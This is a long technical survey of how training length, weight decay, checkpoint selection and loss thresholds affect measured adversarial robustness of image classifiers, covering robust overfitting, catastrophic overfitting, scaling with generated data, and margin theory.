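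A weight decay sweep should extend on both sides of the default, because the effects can be quite different above and below it. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues would have found almost no effect had they tested only smaller values. If the best result falls at the end of the range, the sweep should continue until robust accuracy clearly drops. Recording clean accuracy and training loss at every value also helps show whether a drop at high λ comes from underfitting.

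Every method in a comparison needs its own weight decay sweep. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues switched from SGD to ASAM on CIFAR-100. ASAM is an optimiser designed to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. With ASAM and a fixed λ of 0.0005, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.55%. Adaptive decay with ASAM reached 29.54%, an apparent gain of 7 points. When they searched again for the best fixed λ under ASAM, they found 0.00281, which gave 26.38%. More than half of the apparent gain had come from leaving the baseline λ at a value tuned for SGD.

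Methods should also get a similar number of attempts, because the best of twenty noisy results tends to look better than the best of five. Choosing λ on validation images and reporting accuracy on separate test images removes most of that advantage. If the full sweep takes too much compute to run for every method, testing just the default λ, a third of it and three times it will still show whether a published ranking depends on the λ originally used.

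## How training length and checkpoint choice change measured robustness

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test data, or level off, for as long as training continues, so researchers tend to train them for as long as they can. Most researchers did the same with adversarial training, where it can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points.

### The discovery of robust overfitting

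In 2020, Rice and colleagues repeated the original PGD training recipe on CIFAR-10, tracked robust error through the whole run, and found that robust test error began rising partway through. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error at 8/255 reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

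The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. The table gives test error in percent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest.

| Dataset | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in robust error | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
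| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | +13.5 |

The ImageNet figure needs careful interpretation. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network rather than training one from scratch. Its robust error fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its clean error also rose sharply, so the network was getting worse in general, not only under attack.

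Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES, where robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%, and with attacks that limit the perturbation's overall size (its $\ell_2$ norm). The rise was smaller for $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

Because the decline on CIFAR-10 began so soon after the learning rate fell, Rice and colleagues tried other schedules. These included lowering the rate in many small steps, linearly, or along a cosine curve, and raising it once before lowering it once. Robust overfitting appeared with all of them, and none produced a best checkpoint as good as the stepwise schedule's. The timing of the drop mattered little. On a smaller network, a ResNet-18, moving it from epoch 100 to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 changed the best robust error by at most 0.7 points. Robust overfitting can also start without a drop, as it did in the SVHN network, which started at a learning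 rate of 0.01 and began to overfit before its first drop.

A bigger network didn't prevent the decline either. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the wider network's error still rose by seven percentage points between its best checkpoint and its final one.

### Early stopping compared with other remedies

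Statisticians have long penalised large weights to reduce overfitting, and deep learning researchers also use data augmentation. Rice and colleagues tested several of these remedies on the ResNet-18 and tuned each one. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. They also tested a semi-supervised method, which adds 500,000 unlabelled images and uses an ordinary classifier to label them.

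| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| L2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Early stopping alone reached a robust error of 46.9%, and no penalty or augmentation matched that at the end of training. (Rice and colleagues give two final figures for the L2 penalty, and only the higher one fits the 8.8-point rise they report.) Weak penalties left most of the overfitting in place, while strong ones removed it but caused underfitting. Ghiasi and colleagues later found the same pattern for weight decay.

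When combined with early stopping (middle column), only the extra images helped much. With cutout, mixup or the L2 penalty, the lowest robust error was within 0.4 points of the 46.7% the network reached without them, a difference too small to mean much in single runs. The extra images lowered it to 40.2%, but some of that gain may be luck. Robust error in that run swung by almost ten points between epochs after training had settled, and the lowest of many fluctuating values will look better than a typical one.

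### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting it

Choosing the checkpoint by its test-set score makes the model look more robust than it is, because the best score is partly due to chance. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by holding back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those images had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The difference in this run was only 20 of the 10,000 test images.

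A sample of 1,000 images measures a robust accuracy near 53% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, but choosing a checkpoint depends on differences between checkpoints on the same images, which are less noisy. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference is about one point. That is small enough to distinguish the best checkpoint from a final one several points worse, but not to distinguish neighbouring epochs. When the curve is smooth, choosing the wrong neighbour lowers robust accuracy only slightly. The loss could be larger in a run that fluctuates as much as the semi-supervised one, so the 0.2-point result doesn't justify selecting checkpoints on test data elsewhere.

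The best checkpoint shows how robust a method can make a network when someone monitors robust accuracy and stops training in time. The final checkpoint shows the result without early stopping, and the gap between the two measures robust overfitting. In the tests of remedies, mixup and the L2 penalty were almost equal at their best (46.3% and 46.4%) but at least two points apart at the end. A paper that compared only final checkpoints could present mixup as a better defence, although its advantage would disappear with early stopping. But mixup is less sensitive to when training stops, a practical benefit that readers would miss if the paper reported only the best checkpoints.

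The final robustness figure also depends on the length of the schedule, so researchers should report the number of epochs with it, and preferably the epoch of the best checkpoint too. Averaging the figure over the last few epochs, as Rice and colleagues did, keeps one unusually good or bad epoch from determining the result.

### Why robustness falls late in training

Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. Several explanations start with memorisation. Standard "one-hot" labels assign all the probability to one class, so a network can match them on a difficult image only by becoming very confident about it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks memorised attacked training images even with random labels, and proposes memorisation of one-hot labels as a possible cause of robust overfitting.

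*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how networks memorise training images in both standard and adversarial training. In one standard-training experiment, the researchers stopped training on images that the network already predicted with high confidence. The training loss rose by only 0.01, which suggests that the network had memorised those images and could retain them without further training. In adversarial training, a network tends to become confident about the clean and attacked versions of an image together. On this view, longer training does harm as long as the network keeps memorising more images.

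Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tried to identify the training images responsible for robust overfitting. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images, which the researchers call robustly unlearnable for that architecture. They then built training sets in which these images replaced 0% to 20% of the images that every network had learned. Robust overfitting increased with the share of unlearnable images. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation observed during ordinary training because it changed the suspected cause directly.

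Their theory explains how a few such images could damage the whole network. It describes a two-layer network that can represent one robust feature of the data but not another. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The network learns the feature it can represent. Its loss on images with that feature falls, and their gradients fade.
2. The images with only the other feature still produce large gradients. The network can reduce their loss only by memorising random noise in them, and an attacker can use the memorised noise pattern to override the useful feature in new images.

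Lee and Chung proved that robust test error approaches zero if the training set contains only learnable images, but stays at about one half or more if it contains a small share of unlearnable ones and training lasts long enough. Test images that the network could classify robustly after the first stage lose that robustness in the second. The number of steps before this happens is proportional to

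$$\frac{N}{\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\eta$ the learning rate, with the other quantities in the model fixed. A larger training set should therefore postpone the decline.

The number of unlearnable images can't fully explain the losses. Lee and Chung found only 1,697 such images for WRN-28-10, a third as many as for ResNet-18, yet WRN-28-10 lost 8.2 points in the original experiment.

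They also tested adversarial distillation, in which a network learns to match the class probabilities of an already robust "teacher" network instead of one-hot labels. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.53 points when it was uncertain about them. Final accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack averaged 42.46% with the confident teacher and 54.97% with the uncertain one. Roughly half of that 12.5-point gap came from the difference in decline after the peak, and the rest already existed at the peak.

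Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give another account, based on which features the network uses. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". While the loss is high, learning both kinds of feature lowers it. Once the loss is low, the extra score for "truck" is one of the few errors left to remove, so the network relies less on wheels and more on details that only cars have. This lowers the loss on training images but leaves the network with less evidence to use when an attacker disturbs those details.

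To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each last-layer feature contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class and compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two classes use the same features in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. They then added up the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of different CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows how this sum changed in a 200-epoch run at 8/255.

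| Checkpoint | Robust accuracy | Total similarity | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 36.9% | 16.7 | 0.19 |
| Best | 47.8% | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| Final | 42.5% | 9.0 | 0.10 |

Feature sharing rose and fell with robust accuracy, and the researchers saw similar declines late in training on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a vision transformer. They also compared the two checkpoints on images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the final checkpoint did not. For one image of a car, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including a wheel, while the final checkpoint used mainly the roof. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, feature sharing hardly changed between the two checkpoints.

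However, this measure isn't a substitute for robust accuracy, since the final network shared fewer features than the network at epoch 10 but was 5.6 points more robust. The researchers also didn't force a network to keep its shared features while holding everything else fixed, so the loss of sharing could be a symptom of memorisation instead of a separate cause. If their explanation is right, longer training should become harmful once the training loss is low, and softer labels should delay the harm because they penalise a little extra "truck" score less. They did find that distillation preserved the shared features.

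Neither memorisation nor feature sharing explains why robust accuracy should jump when the learning rate drops and then decline. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024), Xu and Zhang connect both events to the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. SGD becomes unstable in a direction where the curvature $h$ exceeds

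$$\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta},$$

where $\kappa$ is the momentum. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 but 380 at 0.01. A high learning rate therefore keeps the network in regions where the loss is fairly flat, and a drop lets it move into sharper ones.

Random choice of batches also makes the weights fluctuate around their average. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$ and the fluctuation has variance $s^2$, this adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$ to the expected loss. Cutting the learning rate tenfold quickly shrinks $s^2$ by about the same factor, so the network improves at once. As adversarial training continues, the curvature and the gradient noise both grow. Xu and Zhang estimated that from epoch 100 to epoch 150 the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. In standard training, both fell close to zero after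 the learning rate reached 0.001.

The curvature account predicts that extra epochs hurt robustness mainly after the learning rate has fallen. The early decline on SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, fits this prediction. But the theory relies on simplifying assumptions about the distribution of the weights, and the measurements cover only the 20 directions with the most curvature. The theory also doesn't fully match the end of the run, because the second learning-rate drop, at epoch 150, again reduced the penalty from the fluctuations, yet robust test accuracy then fell further.

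### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that affects training with a one-step attack. Accuracy against a multi-step attack such as PGD falls abruptly to near zero, instead of declining by a few points over many epochs, even though the network has learned to resist the one-step attack used in training.

Running PGD on a single batch of training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network fails even on images it has trained on. Detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images, because robust accuracy falls on those while still rising on training images.

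Training with a one-step attack can lead to collapse or to gradual overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with the recommended one-step attack, which moves each pixel value by 10/255, the network eventually collapsed. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error still rose gradually from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end. A 50-epoch run, with a learning rate that rose once and then fell, ended at 53.2% robust error without checkpoint selection. Choosing a suitable training length had much the same effect as early stopping, although fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more epochs brought the overfitting back.

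Wei and colleagues also applied their measure of feature sharing to a one-step run. After the collapse, the measure fell to 2.1, far below the 9.0 of the ordinary overfitted network. They take this as a sign that both failures involve losing shared features. But a network with almost no robust accuracy could hardly use robust features of any kind, so the low value isn't evidence that the two failures have the same cause.

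A one-step recipe that works for 15 or 30 epochs may collapse when someone reruns it for longer. A table of best checkpoints would not show this if the peak came before the collapse.

### When longer training helps

If robust overfitting comes from fitting a limited set of images too closely, more images should delay or prevent it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this with images generated by a diffusion model that was trained only on CIFAR-10. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and counted every 50,000 training images, photographs or generated, as one epoch, so runs of equal length used the same amount of computation. They chose the best epoch on validation images and measured AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, on the test set.

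| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57 | 44.89 |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13 | 44.58 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69 | 63.84 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66 | 65.63 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31 | 66.60 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14 | 67.10 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31 | 67.30 |

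Without generated images, training to epoch 400 lowered robustness by almost ten points compared with stopping near epoch 86. With 20 million generated images, early stopping made no real difference, and 400 epochs was too short. Generated images made up 80% of each batch, so 400 epochs used only 16 million of them, less than one full pass through the set. Training for 800 epochs added about two points.

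The gains then shrank, and going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs added only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points across a separate set of five runs with different seeds, so a gain that small could be chance. They kept weight decay at 0.0005 for every training length. The best weight decay tends to get smaller with more updates, so retuning it might have changed the benefit of the longest runs.

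Another experiment varied the number of generated images and kept training at 400 epochs. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing the number of training images drawn up to the best epoch by the number of distinct images available.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at end | Average uses per image by best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 91 |
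| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 91 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 73 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 36 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 19 |

In the four runs that overfitted, the peak came after the network had used each image an average of about 70 to 90 times. The runs with more data ended before reaching that point. This agrees well with Lee and Chung's prediction that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the training set. It also suggests that 500,000 generated images might not be enough for a run of 1,000 epochs or more.

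The pattern fits the curvature account less easily. Wang and colleagues doubled the length of training without generated images and stretched the learning-rate schedule, but the best epoch moved only from 86 to 88. The number of passes over the data seems to have mattered more than how far the schedule had progressed.

Repetition can't be the only factor, though. In the 2,400-epoch run, the network trained on each original photograph about 480 times, with no visible loss of robustness. Perhaps the constant supply of less familiar images keeps the network from learning a solution that suits only the photographs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

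Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and longer training. In the runs behind their estimates, the network saw almost every generated image only once, so the number of images $D$ was also the length of training. Five million images equal 100 CIFAR-10 epochs. For a given quality of generated image, they modelled the loss on attacked test images as

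$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is now the number of weights in the network and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network reduces the first term and longer training reduces the second, but neither reduces $E$. With good generated images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.0 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many images.

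Extra epochs help less when the generated training images are poor, so the best balance between network size and number of training images depends on image quality. With the worst generator tested, the best use of ten times the computation was to train a network more than five times as large on less than twice as many images.

The estimates implied that the previous record holder, a network from Wang and colleagues with 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and it reached 71.59%. With more computation, they trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million images and reached 73.71%, a record at the time. That training was equal to 10,000 CIFAR-10 epochs, compared with 2,000 for Wang and colleagues' network. Rerunning either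 recipe for only the 110 or 200 epochs common in older papers would mostly measure undertraining.

Even with unlimited good data, the fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy as training gets longer. When three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network, they often couldn't recognise the original class either. Their accuracy averaged about 90%, assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from attacks that change what the picture appears to show, and no amount of training should remove those. The human accuracy figure is uncertain because only three people viewed the images.

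### Training length in graph networks

Extra epochs can also reduce robustness in networks that never undergo adversarial training. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which classify items using the items' features and the links between them. The paper derives an upper limit on how far an attack can move a network's output, and this limit grows with the number of epochs.

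The argument follows the size of the weights. Let $W_0$ be the initial weights of a layer and $W_*$ the solution that training approaches. If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $M$, one step of gradient descent can multiply the distance from $W_*$ by at most $1+\eta M$. The learning rate in the analysis is at most $1/M$, so this factor is at most 2. After $t$ epochs, with one step in each, the weights satisfy

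$$\|W_t\| \le 2^t\,\|W_0\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*\|.$$

The product of these limits across the layers, multiplied by the perturbation size $\epsilon$, bounds how far an ordinary network's output can move. For graph networks, the bound also includes factors that depend on the graph.

This bound is a weak basis for predicting vulnerability. The inequality allows the distance between the weights and the solution to double at every step, although training is supposed to reduce it. For two layers and 100 epochs, the bound contains a factor of $2^{200}$, about $10^{60}$. Replacing 2 with $1+\eta M$ slows the growth when the learning rate is small, but the bound still rises with every epoch. It also limits how far the output can move, not the number of wrong answers, and larger weights can increase that movement without changing any prediction.

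Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker could add or remove links, up to a limit that ranged from 10% to 40% of the number in the graph. As training continued, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, but accuracy under attack peaked before the end of training and then declined.

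The decline matches the direction of the bound, but the bound doesn't explain the initial rise, and the experiments don't show that growing weights caused the decline. The same researchers derived another bound under a stronger assumption about the loss, called strong convexity. In that bound, the influence of the initial weights shrinks with each epoch, and longer training no longer loosens the limit. The losses of deep networks generally don't meet that assumption, so the theory doesn't establish whether extra epochs should help or harm a particular network.

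## Stopping training at a chosen loss

After the same number of epochs, one model may fit its training data closely while another still makes many errors on it. Robust accuracy can change by several points between those two stages, so a comparison at equal epochs partly measures how fast each model learns. Some researchers therefore compare models when they reach the same training loss.

### The procedure in practice

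Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent. Comparing them after the same number of epochs would not have been very informative, because gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, while sign descent moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step. In the convolutional networks, the learning rate was 0.1 for gradient descent but 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at the larger rates they tried.

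They trained these networks on parts of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and stopped at a loss threshold of 0.001, or 0.1 for large perturbations. When they trained with perturbations, they measured the loss on images attacked with ten-step PGD.

The gap between the algorithms grew with the perturbation radius, but because of the looser threshold, the networks at the largest radii were also at an earlier stage of fitting. The two algorithms had equal losses within each comparison, so the gap at any one radius is a fair measurement. The trend across radii is less certain because the threshold changed too.

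The loss threshold matters because the theory behind the study describes where training ends up. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for linear models that can classify every attacked training point correctly, adversarial training approaches the solution with the smallest weights, where the measure of size depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent minimises the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, minimises the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

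The $\ell_1$ norm suits an attacker who can change every input value by up to $\epsilon$. For a linear model with weights $w$, the smallest such change that reaches the decision boundary from a correctly classified point $x$ is

$$\frac{|\langle w, x\rangle|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In simulations with 512 input values, the two algorithms generalised about equally well without perturbations. With adversarial training on few examples, coordinate descent did better by more than 20 points. Both algorithms approach their final solutions only as the loss goes to zero, so stopping at a high loss could end training before much of this difference appears.

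### Margins at low loss

Once a neural network classifies every training example correctly, training can lower the loss just by scaling up the weights, which doesn't change the network's predictions. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is still learning anything useful. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that a quantity unaffected by this scaling keeps improving.

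Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, has this property if it has no bias terms, and $k$ is then its number of layers. For training example $n$, let $q_n(\theta)$ be the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The normalised margin of the network is

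$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^{\,k}}.$$

Scaling the weights leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio can still dip briefly during training, so Lyu and Li used a smoothed version. For the exponential loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n e^{-q_n(\theta)}$, it is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log\big(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big)}{\|\theta\|_2^{\,k}}.$$

They studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps and proved that, once $\mathcal{L}$ is below 1, the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weight vector changes. The loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the gap between the smoothed and normalised margins disappears. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the normalised margin, but that point may not be the maximum. A similar result holds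 for ordinary gradient descent with small steps on smooth networks.

For cross-entropy, the theorem takes effect when $\mathcal{L}$ falls below $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. This $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum over the training set, while most software reports an average. On all 60,000 MNIST training images, the average loss would have to be below about 0.000012. An average of 0.001 is low enough only for training sets of up to 693 images. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001 are therefore both too high for the theorem to guarantee a rising margin on full datasets.

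The formula also shows that if two networks have the same loss $\mathcal{L}$, the one with the smaller weight norm has the larger smoothed margin. In a four-layer network, a weight norm 20% smaller makes the margin about 2.4 times as large. Runs with different weight decay could therefore have different margins even if they stop at the same loss. The theorem assumes no weight decay, so it doesn't predict how the margins of these runs would change if training continued.

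Lyu and Li proved that, at a constant learning rate, the loss eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so going from 0.1 to 0.001 could take on the order of a hundred times as many steps. To reach much lower losses, they set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the current loss, and stored the logarithm of the loss because the loss itself became too small for the computer to store.

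They used this schedule to train a four-layer convolutional network on unmodified MNIST images. The network had no bias terms after the first layer. They saved it at five points.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
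| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.001180 | 99.1% |

They then used an attack that searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the prediction. For perturbations smaller than about 0.2, the five networks had almost the same robust test accuracy. For larger perturbations, robust accuracy increased with each network from the first to the fourth. The fifth was clearly more robust than the first, but little or no better than the fourth.

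The normalised margin grew about 21-fold over the experiment, but robustness did not increase in proportion. Lyu and Li point out that the margin gives only a lower bound on how far an attacker must move an input to change its classification. If $\hat q$ is an example's margin after rescaling the weights to length 1, and $\beta$ limits how fast that margin can change as the input changes, the distance is at least $\hat q/\beta$. If $\beta$ also grows during training, it can cancel the effect of a larger margin on this bound.

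The experiment supports longer training in this one setting. But its highest loss, $10^{-10}$, is ten million times lower than 0.001, so it can't show how robustness changes between losses of 0.1 and 0.001, where researchers are more likely to set a threshold.

### Large margins in networks that are easy to fool

Maximising the margin can also lead to a network that is easy to attack. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. Their inputs have $d$ values and length $\sqrt d$. The proof requires each class to make up at least a fixed share of the training set, and the number of examples $m$ to satisfy

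$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3\,(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs. The inputs must therefore be few and nearly at right angles to one another.

Under these conditions, a network with at least one hidden neuron for each training example can be robust enough that an attacker needs a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$ to change its answer on any training input. No network could do better by more than a constant factor, because two inputs are never more than $2\sqrt d$ apart.

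Training doesn't find this network. Vardi and colleagues proved that at any solution where margin maximisation can end, a single perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the network's answer on every training example when it is added to examples of one class and subtracted from examples of the other. When $m$ is proportional to $d$, that length stays constant however large $d$ becomes. The result holds for any network width and any initial weights.

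An example from their paper shows how this can happen. It has 784 training inputs of dimension $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Input $x_j$ has the value 28 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and half of the inputs belong to each class. Both networks in the table have one hidden neuron per training input, and add or subtract each neuron's output according to the corresponding input's class. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on every training input, so they have the same logit margins and loss.

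| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of neuron $j$ | $\max(0,\ 2\langle x_j, x\rangle/784 - 1)$ | $\max(0,\ \langle x_j, x\rangle/784)$ |
| Sum of squared weights | 1,572 | 785 |
| Normalised margin | 0.00064 | 0.00127 |
| Perturbation that changes the answer | At least 14 | 2.83 is enough |

The second network has twice the normalised margin but is far easier to fool. In the first network, the bias of −1 keeps every neuron except the one for the current input well below its threshold. The second has no biases, so each training input leaves the other 783 neurons exactly at their threshold. An attacker can activate all 392 neurons of the opposite class with a small change to each of their inputs, and their combined effect reverses the network's answer. The biases that protect the first network count as weights, so they lower its normalised margin.

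The two theorems are compatible because the normalised margin measures the network's scores relative to the size of its weights, while robustness depends on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The margin and robustness rise together only if the scores don't become more sensitive to the input. Lyu and Li also compared a network with itself at earlier stages of training, while Vardi and colleagues compared the network at the end of training with the most robust one available. Robustness could therefore improve throughout training and still end far below what was possible.

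Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with random labels until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. They used up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, many more than the theorem covers, and at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still changed the answers on all of those examples.

CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 values each, so the theorem would cover at most 1,024 of them even if they were all at right angles to one another, which real photographs are not. An extension allows a larger training set, but only if the examples with the smallest margin satisfy similar conditions. The theorem is also about standard training and the training examples, so we can infer little from it about an adversarially trained network's robust test accuracy.

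### Late gains in robustness under standard training

In adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls late in the run because of robust overfitting. In several experiments with standard training, it rose late in the run instead. These experiments grew out of research on grokking, in which test accuracy rises sharply long after a network has fitted its training data. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed, but robustness can keep improving after validation accuracy levels off.

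In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) called this effect delayed robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with PGD throughout training. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 updates, and by 200,000 it was almost as high as accuracy on unmodified images. They reported similar late gains in smaller convolutional networks, in fully connected networks on MNIST, and in a small language model.

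This result is surprising because standard training normally gives almost no protection at a radius of 8/255. Unlike most networks in robustness research, these had no batch normalisation. When Humayun and colleagues added it to the CIFAR-10 networks, the late gain disappeared or came much later, so the effect may rarely appear in networks that use it.

The attack may also have been too weak. On the photographs it took ten steps of 0.0156, or 0.156 in total, so at the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20, it couldn't reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image. Near-zero training loss can also leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow, which would make a network look more robust than it is.

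*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and still saw robustness emerge during standard training. Since AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, the radius on MNIST was only 0.03, while Tsilivis and colleagues used 0.2 for adversarial training on the same kind of images.

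They also studied Pythia, a family of language models, by perturbing the vectors that represent words. Robustness also rose in these models, but relatively earlier in training. They suggest that the much larger training set causes the earlier rise. Humayun and colleagues similarly found that robustness rose sooner when they trained on more MNIST images.

All of this work tries to explain the gains through the shape of the function the network computes. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear formula in each. The boundaries between regions are where some neuron switches on or off. Local complexity measures how densely these boundaries are packed around the data. To estimate it, Humayun and colleagues placed a small frame of points around an input and counted the neurons that were on at some points and off at others.

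Experiments have found that local complexity usually falls at first, rises while the network fits its training data, and then falls again. Robustness improves during the second fall, when the boundaries between the network's linear regions move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary. This leaves the output closer to linear around each input.

Patel and Montúfar (2025) gave this explanation some theoretical support in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They proved that local complexity limits the average steepness of the network's output over the data, and a less steep output is harder to attack with small steps. The limit also depends on how much the later layers can amplify a change, so steepness can rise while local complexity falls. This happened in some of their MNIST runs, although robustness still improved late in training. Robustness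 also improved late in training on CIFAR-10, but their fully connected networks classified those images poorly.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. Late in training, a few values inside their networks grew far larger than the rest, and they argue that these values push the data away from the boundaries. When they set the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived the attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, and local complexity rose from 47.6 to 62.0. Setting four random values to zero had almost no effect. But removing the large values also cut clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network.

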